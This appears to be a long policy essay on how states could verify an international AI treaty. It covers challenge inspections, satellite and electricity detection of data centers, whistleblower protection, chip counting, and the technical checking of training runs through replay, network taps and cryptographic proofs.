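Other research on how states might verify an AI agreement has mostly dealt with the technology and left the terms of access open.

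*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how nuclear inspectors investigate suspected secret sites, using tips volunteered by intelligence agencies and their own limited information. For AI, Baker concentrates on verification mechanisms built into advanced chips. An appendix describes how inspectors might detect chips at undeclared locations, but he presents the scheme as hypothetical, not as a recommendation.

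Baker's main advice is to start with an incomplete system whose legal powers can expand quickly when governments want them to. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all followed weaker ones. International inspectors started with research reactors and later covered all of a state's nuclear facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. On that view, a weak challenge inspection clause is better than none, provided that members can strengthen it later. The November draft would make that difficult, since either power could veto the change.

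*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) compares ten verification methods and lists data center inspections among those that need the suspected country's approval. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier MIRI report, surveys a wide range of technical and human methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six layers of verification. One uses security features inside chips, two use separate devices attached to chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programs. Harack and colleagues also mainly ask what states could verify and with which tools.

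*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) instead proposes chips with tamper-proof limits on computation and licenses that must be renewed, which would make a banned training run physically difficult. If this worked, inspectors would mainly need to look for older chips and for chips whose limits someone had removed. But millions of existing chips lack such limits, and inspectors might still have to check that new chips were intact.

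None of these works is a treaty text that sets a voting rule, a deadline and a procedure for choosing inspectors. A government negotiating a challenge inspection clause for AI today would have little to start from except MIRI's drafts and the older arms treaties.

A joint proposal by American and Chinese experts would carry particular weight, and one appeared in September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* summarizes the recommendations of Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who take part in a US-China expert dialogue that began in 2019. Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants clear limits on AI in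 nuclear decisions, a shared definition of human control and a military hotline for AI incidents.

None of the reported "nuclear-style" measures is a right of inspection. The original publication, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, is about acceptable uses of AI in national security, whereas a challenge inspection would concern who is training a model and where. Even the hotline would work only if both sides cooperated during a crisis. According to The Straits Times, Chinese officials declined to answer American calls on the existing military line during the balloon incident of February 2023. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

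### What 33 treaties can teach about inspectors

A group at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre started from past treaties. At a two-day research meeting in April 2026, participants worked with the center's database of arms control agreements. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari then used the database to design an inspection system for a future multilateral AI treaty. Their data cover 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015.

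The AI proposals distinguish treaties by who inspects. States may inspect each other, as they did under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. Thirty American inspectors lived next to a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. A treaty may instead create its own inspectorate, such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), or assign inspections to an existing organization.

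States inspect each other in 95 percent of the bilateral mechanisms. International institutions provide the inspectors in 4.9 percent of the bilateral mechanisms and 47.4 percent of the multilateral ones. These percentages are consistent with 3 of 61 bilateral mechanisms and 18 of 38 multilateral ones, 99 in total. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that there is strong precedent for institutional inspectors in a multilateral AI treaty. Such inspectors are much more common in multilateral mechanisms than in bilateral ones, but just over half of the multilateral mechanisms did not use them. The practical argument for institutional inspectors is better than the argument from precedent. If 100 states all had the right to inspect each other, 4,950 pairs of states would have to coordinate. A neutral team's findings would also be harder to dismiss as a rival's propaganda.

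Their second finding concerns national technical means, such as satellites and signals collection. All ten clauses in the database that forbid interference with them, and all seven that forbid concealment, appear in bilateral treaties. A multilateral AI treaty with such clauses would therefore be new, and the group thinks it would be useful. Both MIRI drafts include such clauses. They may be less novel than they appear, however, because Scher and colleagues point to similar language in Article IV of the test-ban treaty, which is multilateral. The database may classify that article differently.

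The group also found that mechanisms with institutional inspectors use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as those in which states inspect each other. For instance, the IAEA has cameras and seals at declared nuclear facilities, and the test-ban organization has a network of 337 monitoring facilities. The group therefore concludes that an AI treaty should rely mainly on continuous monitoring, with visits as a backup.

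All three findings describe what negotiators agreed to, so they are useful evidence of what governments will accept, but they don't show which mechanisms caught violations. The 99 mechanisms are also not independent decisions, because several may come from the same treaty. A handful of long American-Soviet agreements could account for much of the bilateral pattern.

The group acknowledges limits to the comparison with AI. Sarin has no civilian use, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. AI capabilities change on cycles of six to 24 months, so inspection procedures would need constant revision. Inspectors would also be hard to recruit, because international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A shortage of qualified inspectors would make MIRI's approval rule more of a problem,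 because state B could rule out every suitable candidate with fewer rejections.

### An alarm instead of an accusation

The Uppsala group proposes a new organization for its AI treaty, with three parts. A Global AI Monitoring Network would continuously collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, along with measurements that data centers submit voluntarily. Inspectors would routinely visit the largest facilities and respond to anomalies or members' requests. Anomalies in the computing data would automatically trigger challenge inspections.

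The automatic trigger is meant for cases where a government has good evidence but hesitates to accuse a powerful state, or a state with a powerful protector. The group argues that challenge inspections go unused in such cases, so verification should not depend on someone's willingness to accuse. With the trigger, the network might detect that the furniture warehouse in state B draws 14 megawatts and that its owner recently imported thousands of chips. The organization would then ask for access without state A having to do anything.

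That could also make it easier for state B to admit inspectors, because it would be responding to an alarm rather than appearing to give in to a rival's accusation. Such inspections could become routine, especially if alarms sometimes went off in state A too.

Someone would have to decide what counts as an anomaly, and the group leaves the calibration for later work. The choice involves a difficult trade-off between missed violations and false alarms. Suppose that state B has 5,000 industrial sites of roughly the right size and that one of them is a secret data center. A trigger with a 90 percent chance of flagging the data center, and a 1 percent chance of flagging each innocent site, would produce about 50 false alarms. If the treaty also had MIRI's limit of 20 inspections a year and inspectors picked among the flagged sites at random, their chance of visiting the data center would be:

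0.9 × 20/51 ≈ 35 percent

A stricter trigger for inspections would reduce false alarms but miss more secret data centers. Governments that expected to be inspected often would want a strict trigger, while those that feared secret training elsewhere would want a looser one.

The members could write the threshold into the treaty. Everyone would then know the rule in advance, including a cheating government, which could divide one large data center into several smaller ones that each stayed below the threshold. A fixed threshold would also become outdated quickly as chips and algorithms improved. Alternatively, the organization's staff could set the threshold and keep parts of it secret. That would be harder to evade, but state B could claim that the staff had adjusted the threshold to target B.

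MIRI's drafts let the head of the treaty's staff change the computing thresholds immediately when delay would create a security risk, but the change expires after 30 days unless the council approves it. Negotiators could adopt the same procedure as a compromise for the inspection trigger, but the council would regain control of the trigger after a month. Under the November draft, the United States or China could then use its place on the council to veto any setting that flagged too many of its own sites.

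State B's government could also put pressure on its grid operators, which would provide much of the information about electricity. Voluntary measurements would come only from data centers whose owners chose to send them, and the owner of a secret site would not. Export records are less exposed to these problems because other countries hold copies, but they show only that chips entered state B, not where they went.

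The automatic trigger removes the need for an accuser, but state B must still agree to join the treaty, let the network collect data on its territory and admit inspectors after an alarm. If it wanted to keep them out, it could blame the alarm on a faulty sensor, just as it could blame an accusation on a hostile neighbor. The IAEA's special inspections don't require an accusation from another state either, but the inspected state can still refuse entry.

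The Uppsala group also leaves the access rules for later work, and the value of the automatic trigger would depend on them. If a council had to confirm every alarm, the political hesitation that the group wants to avoid would return. If each alarm instead created an immediate duty to admit a team from a list that state B had already approved, the right to inspect would be stronger in principle than in either of MIRI's versions. But governments would also have to accept inspections that none of them had requested and none could vote to stop.

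## Where would grounds for suspicion come from?

To request a challenge inspection, state A must tell the inspectors which building to visit and why it suspects a banned training run there. Few sources supply both pieces of information. A satellite image can locate a building but seldom reveals what happens inside. Sales records can show that state B bought more chips than it declared, but not where it put them. An engineer who works at the site could supply both, if she is willing to risk talking.

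The sources also differ in how far they depend on state B, which controls much of the evidence against itself.

| Source | What it can show | What it leaves open | Does it need state B's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large buildings with heavy cooling and power equipment | Whether the building holds AI chips, and what they compute | No |
| Aircraft and drones | The same, in finer detail | The same | Yes, permission to fly over |
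| Electricity records | A large load that hardly varies between day and night | What uses the power | Yes, from its utilities |
| Chip sales and ownership records | How many chips a company bought | Where the chips are now | Mostly not, if B imports its chips |
| Interviews with staff | Possibly the place and the purpose | Whether the staff are telling the truth | Yes |
| Intelligence | Possibly the place and the purpose | Whether other governments should believe it | No |
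| Whistleblowers | Possibly the place and the purpose | Whether the person is right | No, but B can punish them |

### What satellites can see

AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and much of the cooling equipment usually stands outdoors. The research group Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI data centers. According to its *Methodology*, cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish a modern site from a warehouse or a factory. Analysts can also estimate a site's power from its cooling. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers, measured the fans and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit. When they have no permit to check against, the true capacity could in principle be half or twice the estimate.

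The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and a capacity of 170 megawatts. But the estimate relies partly on company disclosures, which a government would not make about a secret site.

Ordinary satellite photographs are good for following construction at a known site but poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, by a trained imagery analyst who also worked on Epoch AI's database. In April 2025, for example, the developer of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. The analyst could catch the discrepancy because the location was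 public. She warns that without a known location, even a very large data center may look too generic to identify.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers and may not distinguish either from other industrial buildings. Thermal images help somewhat, because a working data center tends to stay at a steady temperature all day. These images can show that a site is running but not what it computes.

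Aerial photographs have exposed a rule violation at least once. In the spring of 2025, photographs from a chartered aircraft showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, where the Federation of American Scientists puts the permitted number at 15. The company began removing the extra turbines after residents complained. The turbines were large and stood outdoors, so they could be counted from the air. Aerial images can also raise suspicion that a site is breaking a limit on training, but they will rarely confirm it because the chips are inside a building.

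### The ten-megawatt limit

In *How to Catch a GPU* (July 2026), Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory asked how small a data center can be before each detection method fails. They sorted the measures in eight proposals for controlling AI chips into three tasks: stopping the misuse of monitored chips, keeping new chips inside the monitored system, and finding chips outside it. They then compared sites of 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents with ordinary buildings. Finding hidden chips was the first task to become unmanageable as sites shrank.

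They conclude that satellites and other methods can still find most sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, provided no one has deliberately hidden them. A site of that size fits into about 2,000 square meters but needs cooling equipment normally found on much larger buildings. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100-equivalents resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and a site with only 100 has nothing distinctive outside. The warehouse in state B, which draws 14 megawatts, is therefore just large enough to attract attention.

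The 10-megawatt figure is based on one small test. Joshua Clymer built a program that classifies buildings in satellite images as data centers or other buildings. It recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below that size (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). The sample included no data centers between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, and four misses are too few to establish where detection fails. Koopmanschap and Barten also give no false-alarm rate for the program, although a state choosing sites to inspect would need to know how often it labels a factory as a data center.

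They acknowledge that their number comes from a single piece of open research. It shows that detection is possible at 10 megawatts but leaves open whether smaller sites can be detected, and intelligence agencies may do better. They are less sure about deliberate concealment, which they say needs more study. Hiding a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000.

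Whether small sites matter depends on the limit in the treaty. At the efficiency assumed earlier, 1,000 H100s would reach the November draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in:

10^24 FLOP ÷ (4 × 10^17 FLOP per second) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days

A site that satellites would probably miss could thus finish a banned run in a month. Two other proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's survey, one by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and one by Anthony Aguirre, would ban only runs above 10^27 FLOP. The same 1,000 chips would need 79 years to reach that limit, and even the 10,000 in the warehouse would need almost eight. With a limit that high, state A would mainly have to worry about sites large enough to see. But negotiators would have to lower the limit as algorithms improved, and more of the sites that mattered would then be hard to find.

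Electricity records have similar weaknesses. A 10-megawatt load that runs day and night is easy for a utility to notice, but many businesses have one. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate, probably too low, of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above that size. Smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run around the clock, and the United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines.

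### Chips without an address

Chip sales are easier to trace than the buildings that house the chips. A few companies make nearly all the advanced AI chips, and their accounts show roughly how many they sell and to whom. In the Epoch AI data that Koopmanschap and Barten use, researchers traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belonged to Chinese owners as a group and 3.4 million to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden data center.

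The bound is approximate because buyers may no longer have the chips they bought. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* relies on sellers' disclosures and analysts' estimates, and its figures for China leave out smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. The records may still list some of those under buyers outside China. Records from foreign sellers would also become less useful if Huawei and other Chinese companies made more of China's chips.

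Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't reveal where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located facilities holding only 15 percent of the 20.2 million chips. That percentage seems to date from November 2025, when Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* counted 13 American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then. It is therefore an outdated figure, and it measures a share of computing capacity rather than of individual chips.

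Coverage has since tripled. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put it at 44 percent of global AI computing capacity, across 86 sites. The estimate for December 3 is 46 percent, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent.

The increase shows what a determined search can achieve, but mostly where builders leave a public trail. Epoch AI learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports and other databases, then confirms the details with satellite images and permits. Most of the sites are in the United States, where local governments often put permits online. The 96 sites in Epoch AI's *Data Centers* are also very large, with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment. That is an average of about 157 megawatts each, or 11 times the warehouse's total draw. The missing 54 percent is not necessarily secret, because Epoch AI gives priority to large sites and mostly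 leaves out those that opened before 2024.

### People who know

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) relies more on people than on satellites. Three of its six verification layers are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence, and each of these could in principle verify an agreement by itself. Satellite images are only a less robust supplement. Whistleblower programs need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Intelligence reports are hard for other governments to check.

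A secret data center needs builders, electricians, cooling technicians, chip suppliers and AI researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers, a group small enough for governments to notice when many of them change jobs or stop publishing. They rate whistleblower programs as very useful for international verification at every data center size down to 16 H100-equivalents, but expect satellites to help little below 1,000 H100-equivalents.

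Koopmanschap and Barten are more doubtful about small sites, because these employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. A simple calculation supports them. Suppose each person who knows about a site has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 200 such people, the chance that at least one reports it is:

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87 percent

With 20 people, the chance is 18 percent. The real chance may be lower in both cases, because a government can choose staff for their loyalty, and colleagues who fear the same punishment will tend to stay silent together. Whistleblowers therefore can't fully replace satellites at small sites.

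### One hundred innocent buildings

An automatic trigger like the Uppsala group's could produce more false alarms than inspectors could follow up, and state A's own screening has the same problem. Suppose A uses satellite images to screen the 10,000 largest buildings in state B, one of which is a secret data center. A screen that never missed a data center and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of other buildings would still flag about 100 ordinary buildings along with the data center. At MIRI's limit of 20 inspections a year, visiting them all would take just over five years. State B could also complain, with some justification, that nearly every visit had found nothing.

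State A needs a second source of evidence that is unlikely to be wrong in the same cases as the first. Electricity records would be a poor choice because a refrigerated warehouse with unusually large cooling units probably also has an unusually large electricity bill, so it would look suspicious on both tests. Koopmanschap and Barten describe power monitoring and satellite images as independent, which is true in the sense that the data come through separate channels. Shipping records that link AI chips to a company at the address would be better, as would an account from someone who had been inside.

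Suppose this second source wrongly implicates 5 percent of the innocent buildings on the list. The number left is:

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5

With the data center, that makes six suspects, so State A could visit them all in one year and have 14 inspections left. But the second source can also miss the real site. If it detects only half of all secret data centers, always requiring two sources would rule out inspecting the other half. State A would do better to put buildings with two kinds of evidence against them at the top of its list and keep the rest lower down.

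### How much proof is enough?

Each of the six buildings has a one-in-six chance of being the secret data center. The treaty's standard of proof determines whether that is enough for an inspection.

A criminal court would need far more, but an inspection is a way of gathering evidence, not a punishment. Even a "more likely than not" standard would be too strict here. None of the six buildings would meet it, although visits to all six would be certain to find the data center. A sensible threshold depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. If p is the probability that a site breaks the treaty, an inspection is worthwhile when:

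p × (harm of leaving a secret site alone) > (1 − p) × (cost of a needless inspection)

If the harm is 20 times the burden of a needless inspection, the threshold is 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. State B would choose a higher threshold because it bears most of that burden, including the risk to its secrets.

The MIRI drafts require A's evidence to be "credible information", and the council decides whether it is. The chemical treaty requires A to hand over "all appropriate information" but sets no minimum quality, so weak evidence can still lead to an inspection.

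A 17 percent suspicion would very likely be enough for state A under the chemical treaty. Under the MIRI drafts, A would have to persuade a council that might read "credible" as "probable". Under the November draft's consensus rule, the inspected state might even be one of the two members judging the evidence. Drafters could avoid part of this problem by defining credible information as specific facts that give reasonable grounds for suspicion and come from at least one source the staff have checked. That would exclude rumors without requiring state A to prove its suspicion before the inspection.

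### Why state A may hold back its best evidence

State A may have evidence that would persuade the council but be unable to show it without exposing how it was collected. A sharp satellite image reveals how good A's satellites are, and a recorded phone call reveals which line it can listen to. If only five people saw a document, handing over a copy gives state B five suspects. B could then cut off the source, and if the source is a person, imprison or kill them. A would lose its ability to monitor this site and perhaps others.

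The word "appropriate" in the chemical treaty gives A some room to leave such material out. A can also use secret intelligence to learn where to look, then build its case on evidence it can show, such as a commercial satellite image or an export record. Or it can brief the treaty's staff in confidence and let them vouch for the evidence.

Each of these protects the source but makes the case harder to judge, and governments have reason to be wary of intelligence they cannot check. In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The claim rested largely on the word of one defector, and the laboratories did not exist. A treaty that requires convincing evidence before an inspection will therefore favor states willing to expose their sources or exaggerate.

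MIRI's November draft creates an Information Consolidation division to receive intelligence and keep it confidential. Its commentary cites the "third party rule" among intelligence services, under which a recipient may not pass information on without the originator's permission. But the treaty's staff must share everything with the United States and China, with no exception for intelligence. If they received American intelligence about a secret Chinese site, they would have to send it to Beijing, so the United States would probably tell them very little.

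### Protection for whistleblowers

The same rule could endanger whistleblowers, whom the November draft otherwise protects in unusual detail. As Scher and colleagues point out, nothing in the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the IAEA's safeguards protects an informant from their own government. Their draft covers employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers who report a violation in good faith, along with family members and close associates. Members may not dismiss, threaten, prosecute or imprison them, and confidentiality agreements cannot stop them from reporting. Whistleblowers can report anonymously, and members must offer them and their families asylum, travel documents and help with safe passage.

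The draft allows the staff to reveal a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary, which conflicts with the order to pass on everything to Washington and Beijing. If a Chinese engineer reported a secret site in China and gave her name, the staff would have to both protect her name and send it to her government. Negotiators would have to exempt whistleblowers' identities, and any details that could reveal them, from the sharing rule.

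Even then, a whistleblower's protection would depend heavily on the government she had exposed. State B could charge her with espionage and deny that the case had anything to do with the treaty. Mistreating a whistleblower violates the agreement, but the Executive Council would have to find that this had happened, and China or the United States could block a finding against itself. Asylum offers more protection because other governments can grant it without B's consent, but it helps only if she can get out of the country. Scher and colleagues also consider paying whistleblowers. That could bring in more reports, but governments might see it as paying their citizens to defect.

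### The ban on interference

The November draft also protects national technical means. Members may not interfere with one another's satellites and other sensors, or use "deliberate concealment measures" that impede them. Scher and colleagues took the idea from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union.

The first rule forbids state B from blinding a satellite that is photographing the warehouse. It probably doesn't protect A's human agents, since the draft's commentary describes national technical means as remote sensing. The second rule makes concealment a violation, whatever B is hiding. But any roof hides what is under it, and many owners screen their equipment from view or from the weather, so to prove a violation A would have to show that B meant to defeat monitoring.

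Concealment might not be enough to justify an inspection either. The "dangerous AI activities" that can trigger one are those in Articles IV to IX of the draft, and the ban on concealment is in Article X. State A could argue that no one would work so hard to hide furniture, but the council could reject that argument. Adding deliberate concealment to the grounds for an inspection would close this gap.

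## What could inspectors find out at a data center?

Suppose state A wins its vote and inspectors enter the warehouse in state B, where they find rows of servers. They want to know whether the servers contain AI chips, how many there are, and how closely they are connected. They also want to know what the chips are running now and what they ran last month, when A believes the banned training run took place. These questions get progressively harder to answer. In late 2026, inspectors could answer the hardware questions with a floor plan and a list of serial numbers. B could probably deceive them about current use, and they would learn little about past use unless someone had installed monitoring equipment long before the visit.

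### Counting chips and following cables

The count begins with a walk through the whole building. A typical H100 server is a metal box about 36 centimeters high that holds eight chips, so 10,000 chips make 1,250 boxes. The inspectors count the boxes in each rack and open some to check that the contents match the label. They then collect serial numbers, which the manufacturer prints on the hardware and also stores electronically. B's technicians could list the stored numbers for the whole building within minutes, but B's software could also produce a false list. The inspectors would therefore pick servers at random and compare the list with what they read off the hardware themselves. If the entries for one server in ten are false, the chance that a sample of 30 servers exposes at least one of them is:

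1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96 percent

Inspectors can compare the chips' serial numbers with the manufacturer's sales records. If B has imported more chips than it declared, they can find out whether the undeclared chips are in the warehouse and which company bought them. But the manufacturer has to share its records. Nvidia might do so if the US government asked, whereas the records for Huawei's chips are in China.

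Inspectors can learn from the cables what the chips could do together. Chips that train one model must exchange results constantly, so a training cluster needs far more network equipment than a cluster that answers users' questions. In Nvidia's own H100 server, each chip has a 400-gigabit link to the other servers. Inspectors can follow these links to the switches and count the servers connected to them. If all 1,250 servers share one fast network, they can train a single large model efficiently.

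A treaty could make the cables even more informative by limiting the links between groups of chips, an approach *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favors. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to each other but only a slow connection to everything else, enough for text but not for the data that training sends. The warehouse's chips would form 78 or 79 separate groups, and inspectors could largely rule out a big training run by looking at the wiring. The limit would work less well at a site that takes in a lot of video, because the site would need a faster connection, which B could use to bring in model updates from elsewhere.

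None of these hardware checks requires new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) said that inspectors could start counting chips and setting up cameras immediately if governments let them in. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and location of computing power among the things states can verify now or soon.

Remote checks on hardware have also begun, for commercial reasons. Nvidia is making cloud companies outside the United States install its Fleet Intelligence tool, which reports the identity and location of chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia will use the tool during inspections by the US export control agency and will also send people to check delivered chips. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, about 0.5 percent of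 the 20.2 million in the ownership data that Koopmanschap and Barten used. It helps with customers who want to keep buying from Nvidia, but a secret data center would not install it, and a capable government might extract a chip's secret key and fake its location.

How much a chip count proves depends on the treaty. Under MIRI's November draft, the count alone would establish a violation, because 10,000 chips are far above the limit for an undeclared site. If the treaty only limited the size of training runs, B could admit to having the chips and say that they run a chatbot. Drafters can spare inspectors the harder task of finding out what the chips are used for by making undeclared hardware a violation in itself.

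### What are the chips running now?

A person standing next to a server can learn almost nothing about its calculations without special tools. The simplest tool is a power meter on the building's supply. In many training runs, thousands of chips calculate and then pause together to exchange results, so the power draw pulses. When chips are serving users, the power draw follows demand, which usually falls at night.

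B can disguise both patterns. It could run useless calculations during the pauses, as some operators already do to protect the power grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore considers it difficult to classify a state's computing from power use alone. This is easier if inspectors get brief access to the code and can record the power use of known programs. Researchers were still doing initial work on such power signatures in May 2026, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the research organization FAR.AI on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers. Power meters give inspectors only a rough picture of B's computing, so they reveal few secrets and are easier for B to accept.

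Inspectors could learn more from network measurements. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP might have about 100 billion numbers, which take up 200 gigabytes. If many copies of the model train side by side, they have to combine corrections of about that size after every step, and a run has many thousands of steps. A chatbot's replies add up to a tiny fraction of this traffic. The difference between training and chatbot traffic is clearest on the links inside the building, but the volume of data there makes measuring devices hardest to install.

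Inspectors could also use "confidential computing", a feature of some recent chips that can produce a signed statement about the software loaded on them. Both sides would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and its handling of the keys, which would be hard for China if the manufacturer is Nvidia. *AViD Workshop 2026* says that the feature's protection against physical attacks is limited, and that current versions are generally unsuitable for the largest models.

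Even a perfect measurement would show only what the warehouse was running on the day of the visit. Training programs save their progress regularly so that a broken chip does not ruin weeks of work. Once B learns of the inspection, it can save the run, copy the file elsewhere and load a customer-service chatbot, which is all the inspectors would find running.

Training is also becoming harder to distinguish from ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, a model produces large numbers of practice answers, a program scores them, and training adjusts the model based on the scores. Producing the answers can take most of the computation, and on a meter it looks much like serving users. B could produce the answers in the warehouse and adjust the model somewhere else.

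Inspectors could at least make sure that a paused run does not resume from the same machines. They would fill every server's memory with random data and then ask for random pieces of it back. If the server answers quickly and correctly, it has no room left for a hidden model. Naci Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper published by MIRI, estimates that for a few hundred chips this would take tens of minutes for working memory and hours for the built-in drives. Researchers are still experimenting with the method. It would destroy any evidence on the machines, so inspectors should use it last. B may still have a copy of the model in another city.

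### What did they run last month?

Every data center keeps logs of who used which chips and when. B can rewrite these logs before the inspectors arrive, so the inspectors need ways to check what B tells them.

One is to check whether the hours add up. In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. At the efficiency assumed earlier, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes:

10^24 FLOP ÷ (4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip) = 2.5 × 10^9 chip-seconds, or about 694,000 chip-hours

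That is slightly less than 10 percent of the month. To rule out a banned run, B would have to account convincingly for more than 90 percent of its chips' time. If B said maintenance had kept the chips idle for three days, inspectors could check this against the electricity records, because idle chips use much less power. If B said the chips had been busy with lawful work, inspectors would have to check that work.

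Inspectors can check a claim about what a data center trained by running part of the training again. Suppose B says that the warehouse trained a medical model. B gives the inspectors the training data, the program and copies of the model saved at regular intervals. The inspectors pick an interval at random, start from the copy saved at its beginning, repeat the calculation on a computer they trust and compare the result with the next copy. If a tenth of the intervals are false, 50 random checks will find at least one with a probability of 99.5 percent. If only 1 percent are false, the probability drops to 39 percent.

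Small rounding differences can spoil the comparison. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the differences grow over a long calculation. Cankaya argues that B can prevent this by recording a few details, such as the exact chip model, the software versions and how many requests the chips processed together. The inspectors can then reproduce the original order of additions.

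A harder problem is finding a computer that both sides trust to run the test. State B won't send its model to a machine that state A might have bugged, and A won't believe a result from a machine that B controls. Harack and colleagues say such checks would require both a jointly verified data center and special monitoring hardware inside the data centers that states declare.

### Fingerprints taken in advance

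Without that hardware, B could invent a consistent history after receiving notice. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes recording the history as it happens. A small device called a network tap sits on every cable between the data center and the outside world and computes hashes of the passing data. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the data, and no one can reconstruct the data from it. The inspectors receive only the fingerprints, and B keeps the data.

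Months later, the inspectors can pick some fingerprints and demand the matching data. B feeds the data into sealed computers inside its own building. These computers check the data against the fingerprints, rerun the calculation and report whether it was permitted. B fails the check if it has deleted the data or changed a single character, so it would have to decide to cheat before knowing which records the inspectors would pick.

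According to Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, taps on the outside cables would cost less than 0.01 percent of the price of the data center. Checking a training run is more difficult. The tapped perimeter would have to enclose every chip in the run, or the taps would have to handle the enormous traffic inside the building. Inspectors would also have to make sure that no cable or radio link bypassed the taps.

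Cryptography may eventually replace the sealed computers. In November 2026, Anthropic and its partners published FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model produced a given reply without revealing the model's parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a test on a 400-billion-parameter model. Checking the proof for a reply-sized piece of text took about 17 seconds, but producing proofs took about 72 times as much computing per chip as running the model normally. If B had to prove only one randomly chosen reply in a thousand, the extra computing would be about 7 percent. FlashProve covers running a finished model, not training one, and proof that the warehouse ran a chatbot doesn't rule out that it was also used for something else.

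The other tools are at a similar stage. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot system that repeats calculations on one rack of Nvidia H200s, while the warehouse has more than 300 racks. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the startup Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes its failures and successes. In 2025, Baker and colleagues expected that a state could get around monitoring devices in and near chips until research had advanced substantially. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, still found the technical tools unready in a December 2026 survey, *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*. David concludes that an agreement to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centers and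 relying on inspectors and satellites.

Even perfect taps would help a challenge inspection only at a declared data center. In an undeclared warehouse, inspectors would have to rely on the hardware, any data B had not deleted, and what the staff were willing to tell them.

### What a day's notice leaves behind

Hardware is the best evidence at an undeclared site because it is heavy and slow to remove. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so the warehouse's 1,250 servers weigh more than 160 tonnes, not counting the racks, switches and cables. They would fill roughly a dozen large trucks. If two technicians need half an hour to disconnect a server and take it out of the rack, 60 technicians working in pairs would need about 21 hours to remove all the servers.

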